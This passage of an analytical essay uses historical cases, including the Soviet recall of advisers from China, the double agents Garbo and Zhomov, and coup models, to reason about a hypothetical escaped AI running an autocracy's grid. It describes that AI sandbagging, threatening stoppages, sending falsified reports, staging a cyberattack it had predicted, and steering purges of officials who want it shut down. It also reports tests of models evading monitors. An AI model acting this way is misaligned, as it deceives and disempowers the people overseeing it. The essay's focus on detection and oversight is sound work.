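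Others worked on nuclear weapons and missiles. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, list six nuclear agreements signed between 1954 and 1958. In one, signed in October 1957, Moscow promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. Soviet instructors also spread their knowledge quickly. A team of 103 specialists taught a Chinese artillery unit to use missiles, and after three months of individual lessons the Chinese continued the training on their own. Within about half a year, 1,357 soldiers were proficient.

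Moscow limited what its experts could teach the Chinese. Each bomb expert could lecture only on his own part of a 1951 design. When a missile general asked whether he could go further, he received orders not to answer Chinese questions.

### The quarrel and the recall

Shen and Xia argue that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave China nuclear help mainly because he needed the support of its leader, Mao Zedong, against rivals in Moscow. By 1958 Khrushchev was secure. That summer China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting him, and he feared that Mao would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China then spent months avoiding a Soviet request for an unexploded American missile. When the missile arrived, its most valuable sensor was missing.

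Soviet officials began to stall. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the bomb model, then objected to the storeroom's security, while the model reportedly sat in sealed railway cars. In June 1959 they sent a letter suspending delivery, saying it might upset talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev meant this only as a warning, since other military aid continued.

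Relations worsened over communist doctrine. In its note announcing the recall, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) complained that Chinese officials had pressed political tracts on the experts, ignored their advice and apparently spied on them. The embassy also said that Moscow had offered to bring the experts home in 1956–57 and again in 1958, and that both times China had asked to keep them. The note gave only the Soviet side of the quarrel, but if it was right about those offers, Chinese leaders still believed they needed the help.

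China had little time to prepare for the loss of the Soviet experts. Taiwan Today quotes the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, as saying that Moscow told China on 16 July 1960 that every expert would leave within a month. The Soviet note is dated 18 July. Some nuclear experts had already left in June, and the last were gone by 23 August. Time's *The Frigid Friends* described two weeks of trains carrying technicians and their families north, officially because their contracts had expired.

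The embassy offered no terms on which the experts could stay, so although the episode is good evidence of what a withdrawal does, we can learn little from it about what a supplier can gain by threatening one.

### Separating the recall from the Great Leap Forward

Histories commonly put the losses at 1,390 experts, 343 contracts and 257 projects. Spengler (1975), in *Der Abzug der sowjetischen Berater und die Neuorientierung der Wissenschaftspolitik*, takes all three figures from a *People's Daily* article of December 1963, when the two parties were attacking each other in print. The number of experts is roughly right, because Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, told East German leaders that about 1,500 specialists were in China. The other two figures rely on China's account. The 343 were contracts for experts and supplements to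 those contracts, and the 257 were items of scientific and technical cooperation, so neither figure is a count of factories. Spengler also reports that China had finished only 154 of 336 large enterprises planned with Soviet help.

Industrial output then collapsed. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, a Soviet history, reports that China made 46 per cent less steel in 1962 than in 1959, 48 per cent less pig iron, 40 per cent less cement and 13 per cent less electricity. Output of machine tools fell by more than two thirds. The book attributes the collapse to the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign, begun in 1958, to industrialise rapidly with mass labour. It was obviously in Soviet historians' interest to leave out the recall and in Chinese leaders' interest to stress it.

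The Great Leap clearly caused much of the damage. The grain harvest fell by a third, which the loss of industrial engineers cannot explain, and iron output fell partly because the government closed backyard furnaces. But the recall of the engineers and the Great Leap hit many of the same factories in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from national totals how much each contributed.

Giorcelli and Li make more progress by comparing 304 steel plants that all went through the Great Leap. Fires, railway accidents and slow language lessons for interpreters had delayed Soviet deliveries more or less at random. When aid stopped, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. Three of the plants were supposed to copy the same Soviet original. An American visitor in the early 1960s found high-quality steel at the one with trained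 staff. At the second, which had machines but no training, workers copied Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapped much of their output. The third was still using old equipment.

Machines alone raised a plant's performance for about six years. The advantage then faded, and after 20 years it was no longer detectable. Plants that also received training were about 20 per cent ahead of the machines-only plants within 20 years, and about 50 per cent ahead after 40. These figures measure the value of the training, not the damage done by the recall. They also depend partly on reports from managers who had reasons to exaggerate, though separate records of new technology show the same pattern.

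### From the recall to the bomb

The damage to the nuclear programme is easier to see, because the agreements listed what Moscow owed. Shen and Xia report that by September 1960 only nine of 30 promised projects were complete. Nine others shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials, and Chinese engineers often had to start over. Yet China tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last nuclear adviser left.

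China had spent the year between the suspension letter and the recall preparing to build the bomb alone. In July 1959 Zhou Enlai, the premier, told officials that the country would build it without outside help and planned to take eight years. He had the nuclear ministry cut less urgent work and called on the rest of the economy to support the programme. The project's code name, 596, stood for June 1959, the month of the letter.

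By the time the Soviet advisers left, China had about 260 people trained in nuclear engineering and design, and a working research reactor. Soviet specialists had also been installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant, which later produced the uranium for China's first bomb. The departing experts took important blueprints with them, but some left documents with Chinese colleagues.

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the split put the programme on a path to success, and that continued reliance on Moscow probably would not have done so. Both claims can be true if the advisers gave China its foundations and their departure forced it to build on them. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe a China that kept its advisers, but the limits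 on what the advisers could teach make it plausible.

### A threat that wears out

Moscow could recall its advisers only once. After the last of them left in August 1960, China no longer had a reason to accommodate Moscow to keep them. Even the smaller step of June 1959 had backfired. Aleksei Brezhnev, then a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called it a "blunder" because it came too late to stop China from building the bomb and left Moscow without leverage.

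The AI would face the same difficulty with a short stoppage. Suppose it stops running the grid for a week, wins a faster data link, and goes back to work. If the ruler then trains dispatchers for 150 days, a second stoppage will do only a quarter of the damage that the first could have done. The AI would do better to threaten rarely and to ask for things that prevent the host from preparing, such as a say in who trains the dispatchers.

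Woodward and Rogoyski describe a similar reaction by dependent states to the American order of June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and some businesses lost access in the middle of a task. International access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions and certain trusted partners.

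The interruption lasted 19 days for most users, but it changed how governments saw their position. Customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the company was obeying the law. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to American control of satellite navigation. The mere possibility that Washington would deny them GPS led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

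A state may want to leave a supplier but be unable to, since few governments could afford to train a leading AI model. But the order let them rehearse a permanent loss with little harm, because the models came back. A host state would learn just as much about its own weak points if its AI stopped for 19 days, provided that its power grid survived.

### An AI that trains nobody

China recovered from the loss of its Soviet advisers because they had spent years training people to work without them. The autocracy's AI has no reason to do the same. After three years, the ruler's staff are like the steelworkers who had Soviet machines but no training. They can follow the AI's procedures on an ordinary day but would struggle to fix or improve them without it.

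The ruler would also lack most of what the Soviet advisers left behind. The AI's understanding of the grid is stored in its weights and in notes it could delete. The ruler could still give the grid priority, as Zhou did for the bomb, but he would have fewer trained people to assign to it. Repeated threats would lose force more slowly against such a host, because a warning helps it prepare only if someone competent is available to do the training.

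The autocracy would have one advantage over China, which lost its main supplier while under a Western embargo. It could start connecting an open-weight model to a copy of its grid software before any crisis. It could also store the AI's code, logs and working notes on drives that the AI cannot reach. Both measures would help most if engineers practised using these backups, since the steel plants show that equipment achieves little in the long run without people who understand it.

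An analyst can ask how many people in each ministry, when working without the AI, do their jobs better than they did before it arrived. If that number is falling, the damage a stoppage would cause is rising, even if the AI has never threatened to stop working.

### Withholding effort in secret

An AI can also keep working but do the work badly. The Soviet Union did something like this when it stalled on delivering the model atomic bomb it had promised China, but Chinese officials noticed because they had a signed agreement and a delivery date. A host has no comparable record of what its AI can do, so if the AI reports that a problem is too hard, the host may believe it.

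eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model sometimes avoided detection in adversarial tests by deliberately underperforming or by carrying out specific acts of sabotage. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, which OpenAI reads to help monitor its models. Much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Astra often recognises when it is being tested, and Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made its own results much less useful.

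Tests of other models are more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which Claude models acted as researchers inside an AI company. No model began sabotage unprompted, and the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused safety work. When the institute gave models a task with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview continued it 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. All the models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

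Astra is not a rogue AI, and evading the monitors was largely what its testers had asked it to do. Still, the tests show that a model can sometimes hold back without its developer's monitors detecting it, and OpenAI has far better tools than the autocracy would have.

Secret withholding lets the AI shape results without provoking a response, but it is useless as a threat because the host cannot give in to a demand it has not heard. If the AI did poor work whenever the ministry asked for help with a manual backup for the grid, the backup would always be a year from completion. Without any warning, the host would have no reason to start training people, and the AI could repeat the tactic every year.

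Such withholding is also hard to measure. Suppose officials gave the AI the same kind of task under two descriptions, and it succeeded 80 per cent of the time under one and 70 per cent under the other. They would need to grade nearly 300 items under each description to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that gap, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They could grade that many short coding tasks, but not war plans if the ruler commissions only one a year. Officials can also check the AI's account of its work by comparing its results with another model's. If a weaker open-weight model did better at designing the manual backup and worse at everything else, they would have good reason to suspect that the AI was holding back.

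## Checking whether the AI's reports can be trusted

If the ruler asks how many copies of the AI exist abroad, his cyber service will probably use the AI to look for them. He would also get much of what he needs to know about his own position through the AI. In year three, he leaves the AI running because a power cut would lose him 70 and save him an expected 40. Suppose the energy ministry took the 70 from a study that the AI wrote, and the true loss was 30. The ruler should then cut the power, but the AI would have dissuaded him with a false figure.

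Intelligence services have the same problem with controlled agents, spies who appear to work for one service while reporting what an opposing service dictates. A service may trust such agents for decades, even though it employs people to question their reports. The autocracy's AI would decide for itself what to report, without an opposing service directing it.

### Garbo and the Double-Cross System

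During the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, used volunteers and captured German spies to send reports to Germany under British direction. This Double-Cross System began with one agent in 1939 and lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised what the agents reported, listed about 40 of them in his history of the operation. The British controlled practically all of what the Germans thought was their own working network in Britain.

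The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. He first fooled the Germans on his own, writing reports about Britain from Lisbon with the help of a guidebook. The reports contained mistakes a careful reader could have caught, such as a claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. In 1942 MI5 brought him to Britain, where he and his case officer (the officer who directs an agent) invented a network of 27 sub-agents.

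Much of what Garbo sent was true, but it arrived too late to help the Germans or did the Allies little harm. In November 1942 he wrote an accurate letter about convoys leaving for the Allied landings in North Africa. It was postmarked before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised his work. On D-Day, 6 June 1944, he radioed a warning of the Normandy landings, again too late to matter. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais.

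Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Historians disagree about how much Garbo contributed to this, since fake radio traffic pointed the same way and German commanders already expected an attack there. When the attack never came, they had their best reason yet to doubt him, but in late July they told him he had won the Iron Cross. They did not discover during the war that he was deceiving them. The public learned of the system in 1972, when Masterman published his history.

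### The CIA's agents in Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, drove an embassy car from Czechoslovakia to Vienna and surrendered to American diplomats. Anderson and Van Atta reported in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* that he told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been working for Fidel Castro. They also reported that the spies' fabricated information reached Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan. Coffey (2012), in *Castro's Secrets*, a review of a book by the former intelligence officer Brian Latell, puts the number of CIA spies whom Cuba had turned at more than four dozen.

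The public record contains little about specific warnings that CIA officers dismissed. Dozens of their agents stayed free in a police state, which might have made the officers suspicious, but they did not think the Cubans could run such an operation. MercoPress (2012) quotes Latell as saying that "we grossly underestimated the Cubans" until Aspillaga defected.

Aspillaga could have been lying too. A former American counterintelligence expert warned that he might be misleading the CIA and said he sounded "more like a cop" than a senior spy. CIA officers believed him because he gave so many names and dates. Castro then confirmed much of the story. Cuban television broadcast film of CIA officers and their supposed agents at secret drop sites, and the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports that it revealed 27 fake agents. The Los Angeles Times'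 *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reports that American officials dismissed the broadcasts as propaganda. Castro had good reason to boast, but the films were hard to explain away. The CIA found out because Aspillaga chose to leave Cuba's service, and apparently not through any test of its own.

### Soviet sources after 1985

In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, sold the names of the CIA's best Soviet agents to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB arrested many of them and began passing selected material to the CIA through agents it controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Linked to at Least 35 Suspect Reports* (1995) describes 95 suspect reports that the CIA distributed between 1986 and 1994, often without proper warning. Known double agents had supplied 35 of them, and the other 60 came from sources the CIA had some reason to suspect. Senator Arlen Specter said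 that 11 had gone to presidents. According to Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the CIA's director, John Deutch, later put the number at three.

Some CIA officers, unlike the Germans who trusted Garbo, knew or suspected that the sources were false and did not tell the people who read the reports. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the suspicions to 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. In March 1991 the CIA's Inspector General criticised counterintelligence in the division responsible. The practice came to light only after Ames's arrest in February 1994, through a damage assessment and a second investigation by the Inspector General, completed in October 1995. Deutch's *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995) called the failure to inform readers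 "most troubling of all".

The reports probably did limited harm. Specter first said they had led the United States to waste billions of dollars on weapons, but studies by the State and Defense departments found that they had played no significant role in any decision. Larry Combest, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, believed that the information was genuine and that the KGB had passed it on to make its agents credible. That is only partly reassuring, because the British had built up Garbo's credibility in much the same way before D-Day.

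The KGB also sent the CIA a new source, Aleksandr Zhomov, to help protect Ames. Alexander Orleans reconstructed the case in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2025), using public material. Zhomov, who supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow, approached the CIA's station chief on a night train in May 1987. He later handed over an accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost, and blamed the losses on brilliant KGB surveillance and American mistakes. Giving up the list did the KGB little harm because it had already caught everyone on it.

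Zhomov also warned that the KGB was about to send false volunteers to the CIA. The KGB sent them over the following months, and the accuracy of his warning made him look honest. An AI could gain trust the same way by predicting a cyberattack on the host and then launching it.

The CIA had plenty of reasons to doubt Zhomov. He gave vague answers to test questions and dictated how and when to make contact. He said he wanted to leave the country but never asked when the CIA would get him out. Some managers opposed asking him harder questions because doing so might "make him mad". Many in the division also believed that the KGB would never risk one of its own staff officers as bait, a theory that Ames had probably passed on to Moscow. In the end the CIA prepared a false passport and an escape route through Estonia for July 1990, an offer that a real defector would have wanted but that the KGB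 could not let a false one accept. Zhomov did not use them.

### Why the deceptions lasted

All of these agents gained trust by supplying true information that did their controllers little harm. The KGB found this difficult because its officers feared punishment for giving away too much. It would be easy for an AI, since the host keeps it for its accurate work and most of its reports on the grid and on foreign networks would be true anyway.

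The people best placed to expose the agents also had reasons not to. Garbo's chief German handler in Madrid had Jewish ancestry and relied on his successes for protection. Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, a former CIA counterintelligence chief, on officers who refused to believe that the other side controlled their sources, "particularly when promotions were involved". Benjamin Fischer, once the CIA's chief historian, also blamed careerism, and said that running fraudulent agents let the Soviet division hide the loss of its real ones. Fischer had a grievance, having sued the agency over his own treatment. But Deutch drew a similar lesson when he changed the CIA's rewards to favour the quality of recruits over their number.

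The deceivers could also see which lies worked. British codebreakers read German intelligence messages, so they knew what the Germans thought of Garbo's reports. Ames told the KGB which of its false agents the CIA had already identified. CIA officers gave Zhomov lists of what they wanted to know, which revealed what they did not know. In the autocracy, the AI can read the ministries' messages and monitor their telephones, so it may learn within hours whether the ruler believed a report and who objected to it.

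The ruler would first ask the head of the cyber service whether the AI is honest, but that official owes his rise to the AI's successes abroad. He might answer sincerely and still be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Of Knowing and Not Knowing* recounts that three former CIA directors insisted they could not have known that the other side controlled their Soviet sources until they understood the losses of 1985 and 1986.

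### How many checks are enough

Suppose the AI is either honest or lies only when it expects nobody to check. Over three years, officials have compared 1,000 of its reports with things they could see for themselves, such as whether a power line was down, and all were correct. Either kind of AI would have produced that record, so an analyst who put the chance of honesty at 50 per cent before the checks should still put it at 50 per cent.

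Checks that the AI does not expect are worth far more. If a share f of the unchecked reports is false, and officials secretly pick n of them at random and investigate each one properly, then

chance of catching at least one false report = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of reports that are false | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Almost 100% |
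| 20% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If 60 checks find no lies, the analyst can raise the probability that the AI is honest from 50 per cent to about 96 per cent, provided the only alternative is an AI that lies in 5 per cent of its reports. The same result is much weaker evidence against the AI lying in 1 per cent of its reports.

The formula assumes that an investigation always exposes a lie. If it does so only half the time, the chance that 60 checks will catch an AI that lies 5 per cent of the time falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and officials would need about twice as many checks to get back to 95 per cent.

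Keeping the checks secret may be the hardest part in a country where the AI runs the telephones and the door badges. The checkers could roll dice to choose which reports to check after the AI has delivered them, keep their notes on paper, and travel to see things in person. They would also have to keep the results off ministry computers, or the AI would learn which subjects were safe to lie about.

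Random checks limit how often an AI can lie undetected, but one lie at the right moment may be enough. Garbo's message of 9 June 1944 was one of hundreds, and a German officer who checked 60 of them at random would probably have missed it. The host should therefore investigate every report that supports a decision it could not reverse, such as starting a war or dismissing the last dispatchers, and check a random sample of the rest.

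A false report may also be an honest mistake, but officials can check whether the errors tend to favor the AI. If the AI overestimates the difficulty of replacing it nine times out of ten, the host should correct for that bias, whether or not it is intentional.

### Questions for detecting deception

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer noted that analysts often reject the possibility of deception because they see no evidence of it, even though a well-planned deception would leave little evidence. He advised them to keep the possibility open until they had searched systematically for signs of deception and found none.

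Too much suspicion also does damage. Until 1974 James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, treated almost every Soviet volunteer as a KGB plant, and Redmond thought this had paralysed operations against the Soviet bloc. A 1971 CIA study concluded that most of the sources Angleton had condemned were probably genuine. A ruler who believed nothing the AI reported would likewise gain little from sheltering it.

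In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010), Heuer and Randolph Pherson turned this advice into a list of practical questions. Analysts ask whether the other side has a motive to deceive, and whether it has the opportunity and means, including a channel for false information and a way to see its effect. They also ask whether it has deceived people before and how easily it could manipulate the sources in question. Finally, they test the evidence itself, for instance by looking for conflicts between sources.

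When officials ask these questions about the AI as a whole, most of the answers are worrying and none is surprising. It wants to keep its electricity, it writes reports every day, and it may well have hidden its plans from its developer before it escaped. The questions are more useful for ranking individual reports. The AI would gain little if the ruler believed a false report about radar at a foreign port. It would gain a great deal if the ruler believed a false report that the new dispatchers keep failing their tests, so officials should watch the next test themselves.

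The question about manipulation applies to every other source the ruler might use as a check. The AI could alter the analysis of phone records, and it could influence an adviser who reads its summaries each morning. It would have more trouble altering the old security service's paper files or influencing a retired dispatcher who has never worked with it. The AI might also be the ruler's only source of information about threats to himself, which is especially dangerous because fear could make him act before anyone checked.

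Heuer's 1987 essay on Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector whom the CIA had wrongly held as a suspected plant, adds a test based on harm. The more a piece of information would hurt the other side, the less likely that side is to have given it away as bait. Zhomov's list of agents was therefore weak evidence of his honesty, because they had already been captured. If the AI volunteered the location of a hidden copy of itself, that would be stronger evidence, though weaker if it had several other copies.

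### When nobody knows the right answer

Checkers can confirm that a power line is down, but much of what the ruler wants from the AI is expert judgment, such as a war plan or a design for running the grid by hand. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, which also have no known correct answers to check against. An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals, limited to those in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

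Even on these clear cases, other researchers would have picked the same proposal only an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In the wider set of comparisons, researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the text. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Almost all the models scored too close to chance for a test of this size to distinguish their results from guessing.

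The results have limits. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people. The test measures agreement among experts, who can all be wrong. Judging a grid design may be easier than judging AI safety research, because engineers can try out parts of the design. But a rogue AI might write its plans to deceive its judges, and nobody had done that with the TASTE proposals.

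The ruler's experts can check the AI's work more easily if they ask for it in pieces they can test. They might reject a 400-page plan for the manual backup, ask for a procedure that restarts one power station, and follow that procedure with the AI disconnected.

### When a second AI helps

A host short of experts might ask another AI to check the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 30 per cent of false reports. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent of false reports (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same reports, that rises to 30 per cent and the second checker adds nothing. Real pairs fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, both will miss about 20 per cent.

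A copy of the AI itself would be the worst choice for a checker. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about what is going on inside another model. The team built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that had each learned a secret word. These quirks were small and artificial, and a rogue AI's aims might be easier or harder to find, but the result is a reason to build the checker from an unrelated model.

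An unrelated model may still be a poor judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can recognise bad research ideas, included LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model that a host could easily run. Under standard instructions, the model approved every proposal that experts considered sound, but recognised only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. Under more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Newer models may do better, but the host would want people to write the checker's instructions, since a small change in wording can make a critical model approve almost everything.

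The checker's interests matter as much as its errors. The second AI would have a reason to cover for the first if it expected the host to switch it off once the first was gone, and a reason to invent accusations if the host had promised it the first AI's servers. A model rented from abroad might serve its supplier's government. Ideally the checker would have no stake in the outcome, and the host can get closer to that by using a model that keeps no memory between tasks and does not know whose work it is judging.

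The two AIs also need separate sources of information. Garbo's 27 sub-agents seemed to confirm one another's reports, but Pujol and his case officer had invented them all. Two AIs that read the same altered electricity meter will report the same false figure, however different the AIs are. The autocracy therefore needs at least one way to observe or stop the AI that does not depend on anything the AI can alter. To track the AI's electricity use, it could install mechanical meters at both substations and have staff read them each morning. Staff could then type the readings into a computer that runs the checking model and has never been connected to the government's network.

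## Judging the risk when a ruler uses the AI to guard against coups

An autocrat usually has more to fear from his own generals than from foreign armies. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. In the invented autocracy, the AI already reads the country's phone records, so the ruler will eventually ask it to watch his senior officers.

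The ruler may think the AI suits this job better than any person. A human security chief has a home region, a faction and relatives who want government posts, and any of these could draw him into a plot. The AI has no clan or family, and it never sleeps. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence to AI step by step, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect states to find AI officials attractive because they would not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. But they add that this holds only if somebody successfully controls the AI. A ruler cannot take that for granted with a rogue AI.

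### When a guard rebels

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. They have traditionally concluded that rulers in dangerous surroundings run the greatest risk of a coup, because those rulers need the strongest guards.

McMahon and Slantchev think this overlooks what happens after a coup. The officers who overthrew Mali's president in March 2012 still had to fight the Tuareg rebels he had been fighting. A guard that seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies, so power is worth little to it if those enemies are likely to win.

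Their model turns this into a calculation. A guard with competence θ and resources m faces an opponent of strength x, and

chance of winning = θm ÷ (θm + x)

This chance is p(m, x). The ruler's own defences have strength 1. The outside threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home, has strength T. The guard decides whether to rebel, and then whoever survives faces the outside threat.

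Ruling the country is worth 1 to the guard, and death or prison is worth 0. A loyal guard receives a benefit b, provided it defeats the outside threat, so loyalty is worth p(m, T) × b. A rebellious guard pays a cost c and has to win twice, first against the ruler and then against the outside threat. Rebellion is therefore worth p(m, 1) × p(m, T) − c. The guard rebels when that is the larger amount, which simplifies to

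p(m, T) × (p(m, 1) − b) > c

Suppose θ is 1, m is 2, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. A coup would then succeed two times in three. If T is 10, the guard has only a one in six chance of defeating the outside threat. The left side is 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the guard stays loyal. If T is 1, the left side rises to 0.24 and the guard rebels. The guard stays loyal once T exceeds about 5.3.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can prevent the coup. When T is 1, he can cut the guard's resources from 2 to 1, which brings the left side down to 0.1, just low enough to keep the guard loyal. But this also lowers the guard's chance of defeating the outside threat from 67 to 50 per cent. When T is 10, the ruler can safely give the guard resources of up to about 2.9.

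Now suppose the ruler believes T is 10 and the guard knows it is 1. The ruler hands over resources of 2, thinking them well within the safe limit, and the guard uses them against him. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from this gap in knowledge, not from the threat itself. A ruler who overestimates the threat arms a guard who has good reason to rebel, while one who underestimates it is safe from his guard but poorly defended against everyone else.

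Some evidence fits this account. Two statistical studies found that coups are less likely during wars and international crises, when the danger is obvious to everyone. But there are other explanations, such as an army at war having fewer opportunities to stage a coup.

### When the guard also reports the danger

The autocracy's AI may be the ruler's main source on both foreign and domestic threats, because it reads the foreign networks it has broken into and the phone records at home. If so, it could choose the value of T that he believes. Generals have always known more than rulers about foreign armies, but a suspicious ruler could ask a rival general or an ambassador.

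If the AI reports a threat level of 10 when the true level is 1, the ruler may give it 2 units of resources when the safe limit is 1. These resources would include computing power, access to more networks and perhaps authority to lock people out of buildings. The exaggerated report would give the AI the means to take over and make doing so worthwhile. The AI need not intend this at first. If it exaggerated out of caution, it would receive the same resources and could later work out how to use them for a takeover.

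A report about a coup is harder for the ruler to check than a report about troops on the border, where he can send someone to look. If he arrests the accused and no coup follows, the arrests may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plot.

Even an honest AI would accuse many innocent people. Suppose it watches 500 senior officials, two of whom are plotting, and that it detects 95 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. On average it would name about two plotters and ten innocent people, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

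A dishonest AI could hide a chosen victim among those errors. It might add the energy minister, who wants to retrain dispatchers, to its list of suspects and leave out the air force chief, who wants to keep the AI whatever happens to the ruler. Each purge would remove people willing to switch off the AI while making the ruler feel safer.

Foreign analysts might be able to see this pattern without access to the AI's reports. If a tenth of senior officials had argued for limiting the AI, a purge of twelve officials chosen without regard to their views would catch about one of them on average, and would catch six or more less than once in a thousand purges. A result that lopsided could be the AI's doing, but a ruler who likes the AI may also purge its critics on his own initiative. Either way, the country would be losing the people most likely to overrule the AI.

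### Able guards and mediocre ones

A ruler can choose a less competent guard instead of limiting the guard's resources. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) gives a reason to do so. In their model, an adviser can betray the ruler to an enemy. A competent adviser is better at judging whether the enemy will win, and so whether he would gain from betrayal, which means the ruler has to reward him more to keep him loyal. Weak rulers are the most exposed to betrayal and tend to settle for mediocre advisers. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two researchers called this a "toy model" that gives a rough idea but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The 5.3 calculated above has the same limitation.

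In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a newer model, still in progress, in which the adviser can take power himself. An incompetent ruler, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, does best with no deputy. Most rulers choose a moderately able deputy, such as Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very able ruler, such as Kemal Atatürk in Turkey, can risk having a very able deputy.

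Almost any ruler considering an AI that plans better than his whole staff is in Amin's position. By Gehlbach's reasoning, he should not appoint it. He might do so anyway because he thinks of the AI as equipment, and so may not think to ask whether it is too competent.

McMahon and Slantchev reject the idea that rulers must choose between loyalty and competence. In their model a guard's strength is his competence multiplied by his resources, so a ruler who hires a guard twice as competent can halve his resources without weakening him. They therefore expect rulers to hire the most competent guard available and limit his resources. To test this, they traced 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command after Iraq's war with Iran ended in 1988. Over the next few years 19 of them kept their positions or were promoted, whereas Saddam should have replaced them if he had tolerated able generals only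 because of the war. McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive, and they could not find out what happened to four of the others.

Their solution would work less well with an AI. A general who receives half the tanks cannot make more, but an AI good at hacking can gain access to systems that nobody gave it. Its resources would grow with its competence, and the ruler might not see either. In the model, the ruler can observe how competent his guard is. Saddam misjudged competence at the start of the war, when he believed that good party members would make good commanders, and he learned otherwise from battlefield defeats. An AI that hid some of its abilities might never face a test that revealed them.

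For this job, Egorov and Sonin's mediocre adviser looks like the better choice. The ruler could have a weaker open-weight model search the officers' phone records on machines that the fugitive AI cannot reach. The weaker model would miss some plots, including subtle ones involving the stronger AI, but it would be less able to exploit what it learned.

The kind of resources matters as well as the amount. McMahon and Slantchev accept that some military spending, such as on submarines, helps against foreign enemies but is of little use in a coup. Similarly, an AI that studied satellite pictures of a neighbour's tanks would learn little it could use in a coup. An AI that watched the generals would learn what anyone planning a coup would want to know: which officers resent the ruler, which of them have secrets, and who would obey an order to defend the palace.

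### What an AI would gain or lose

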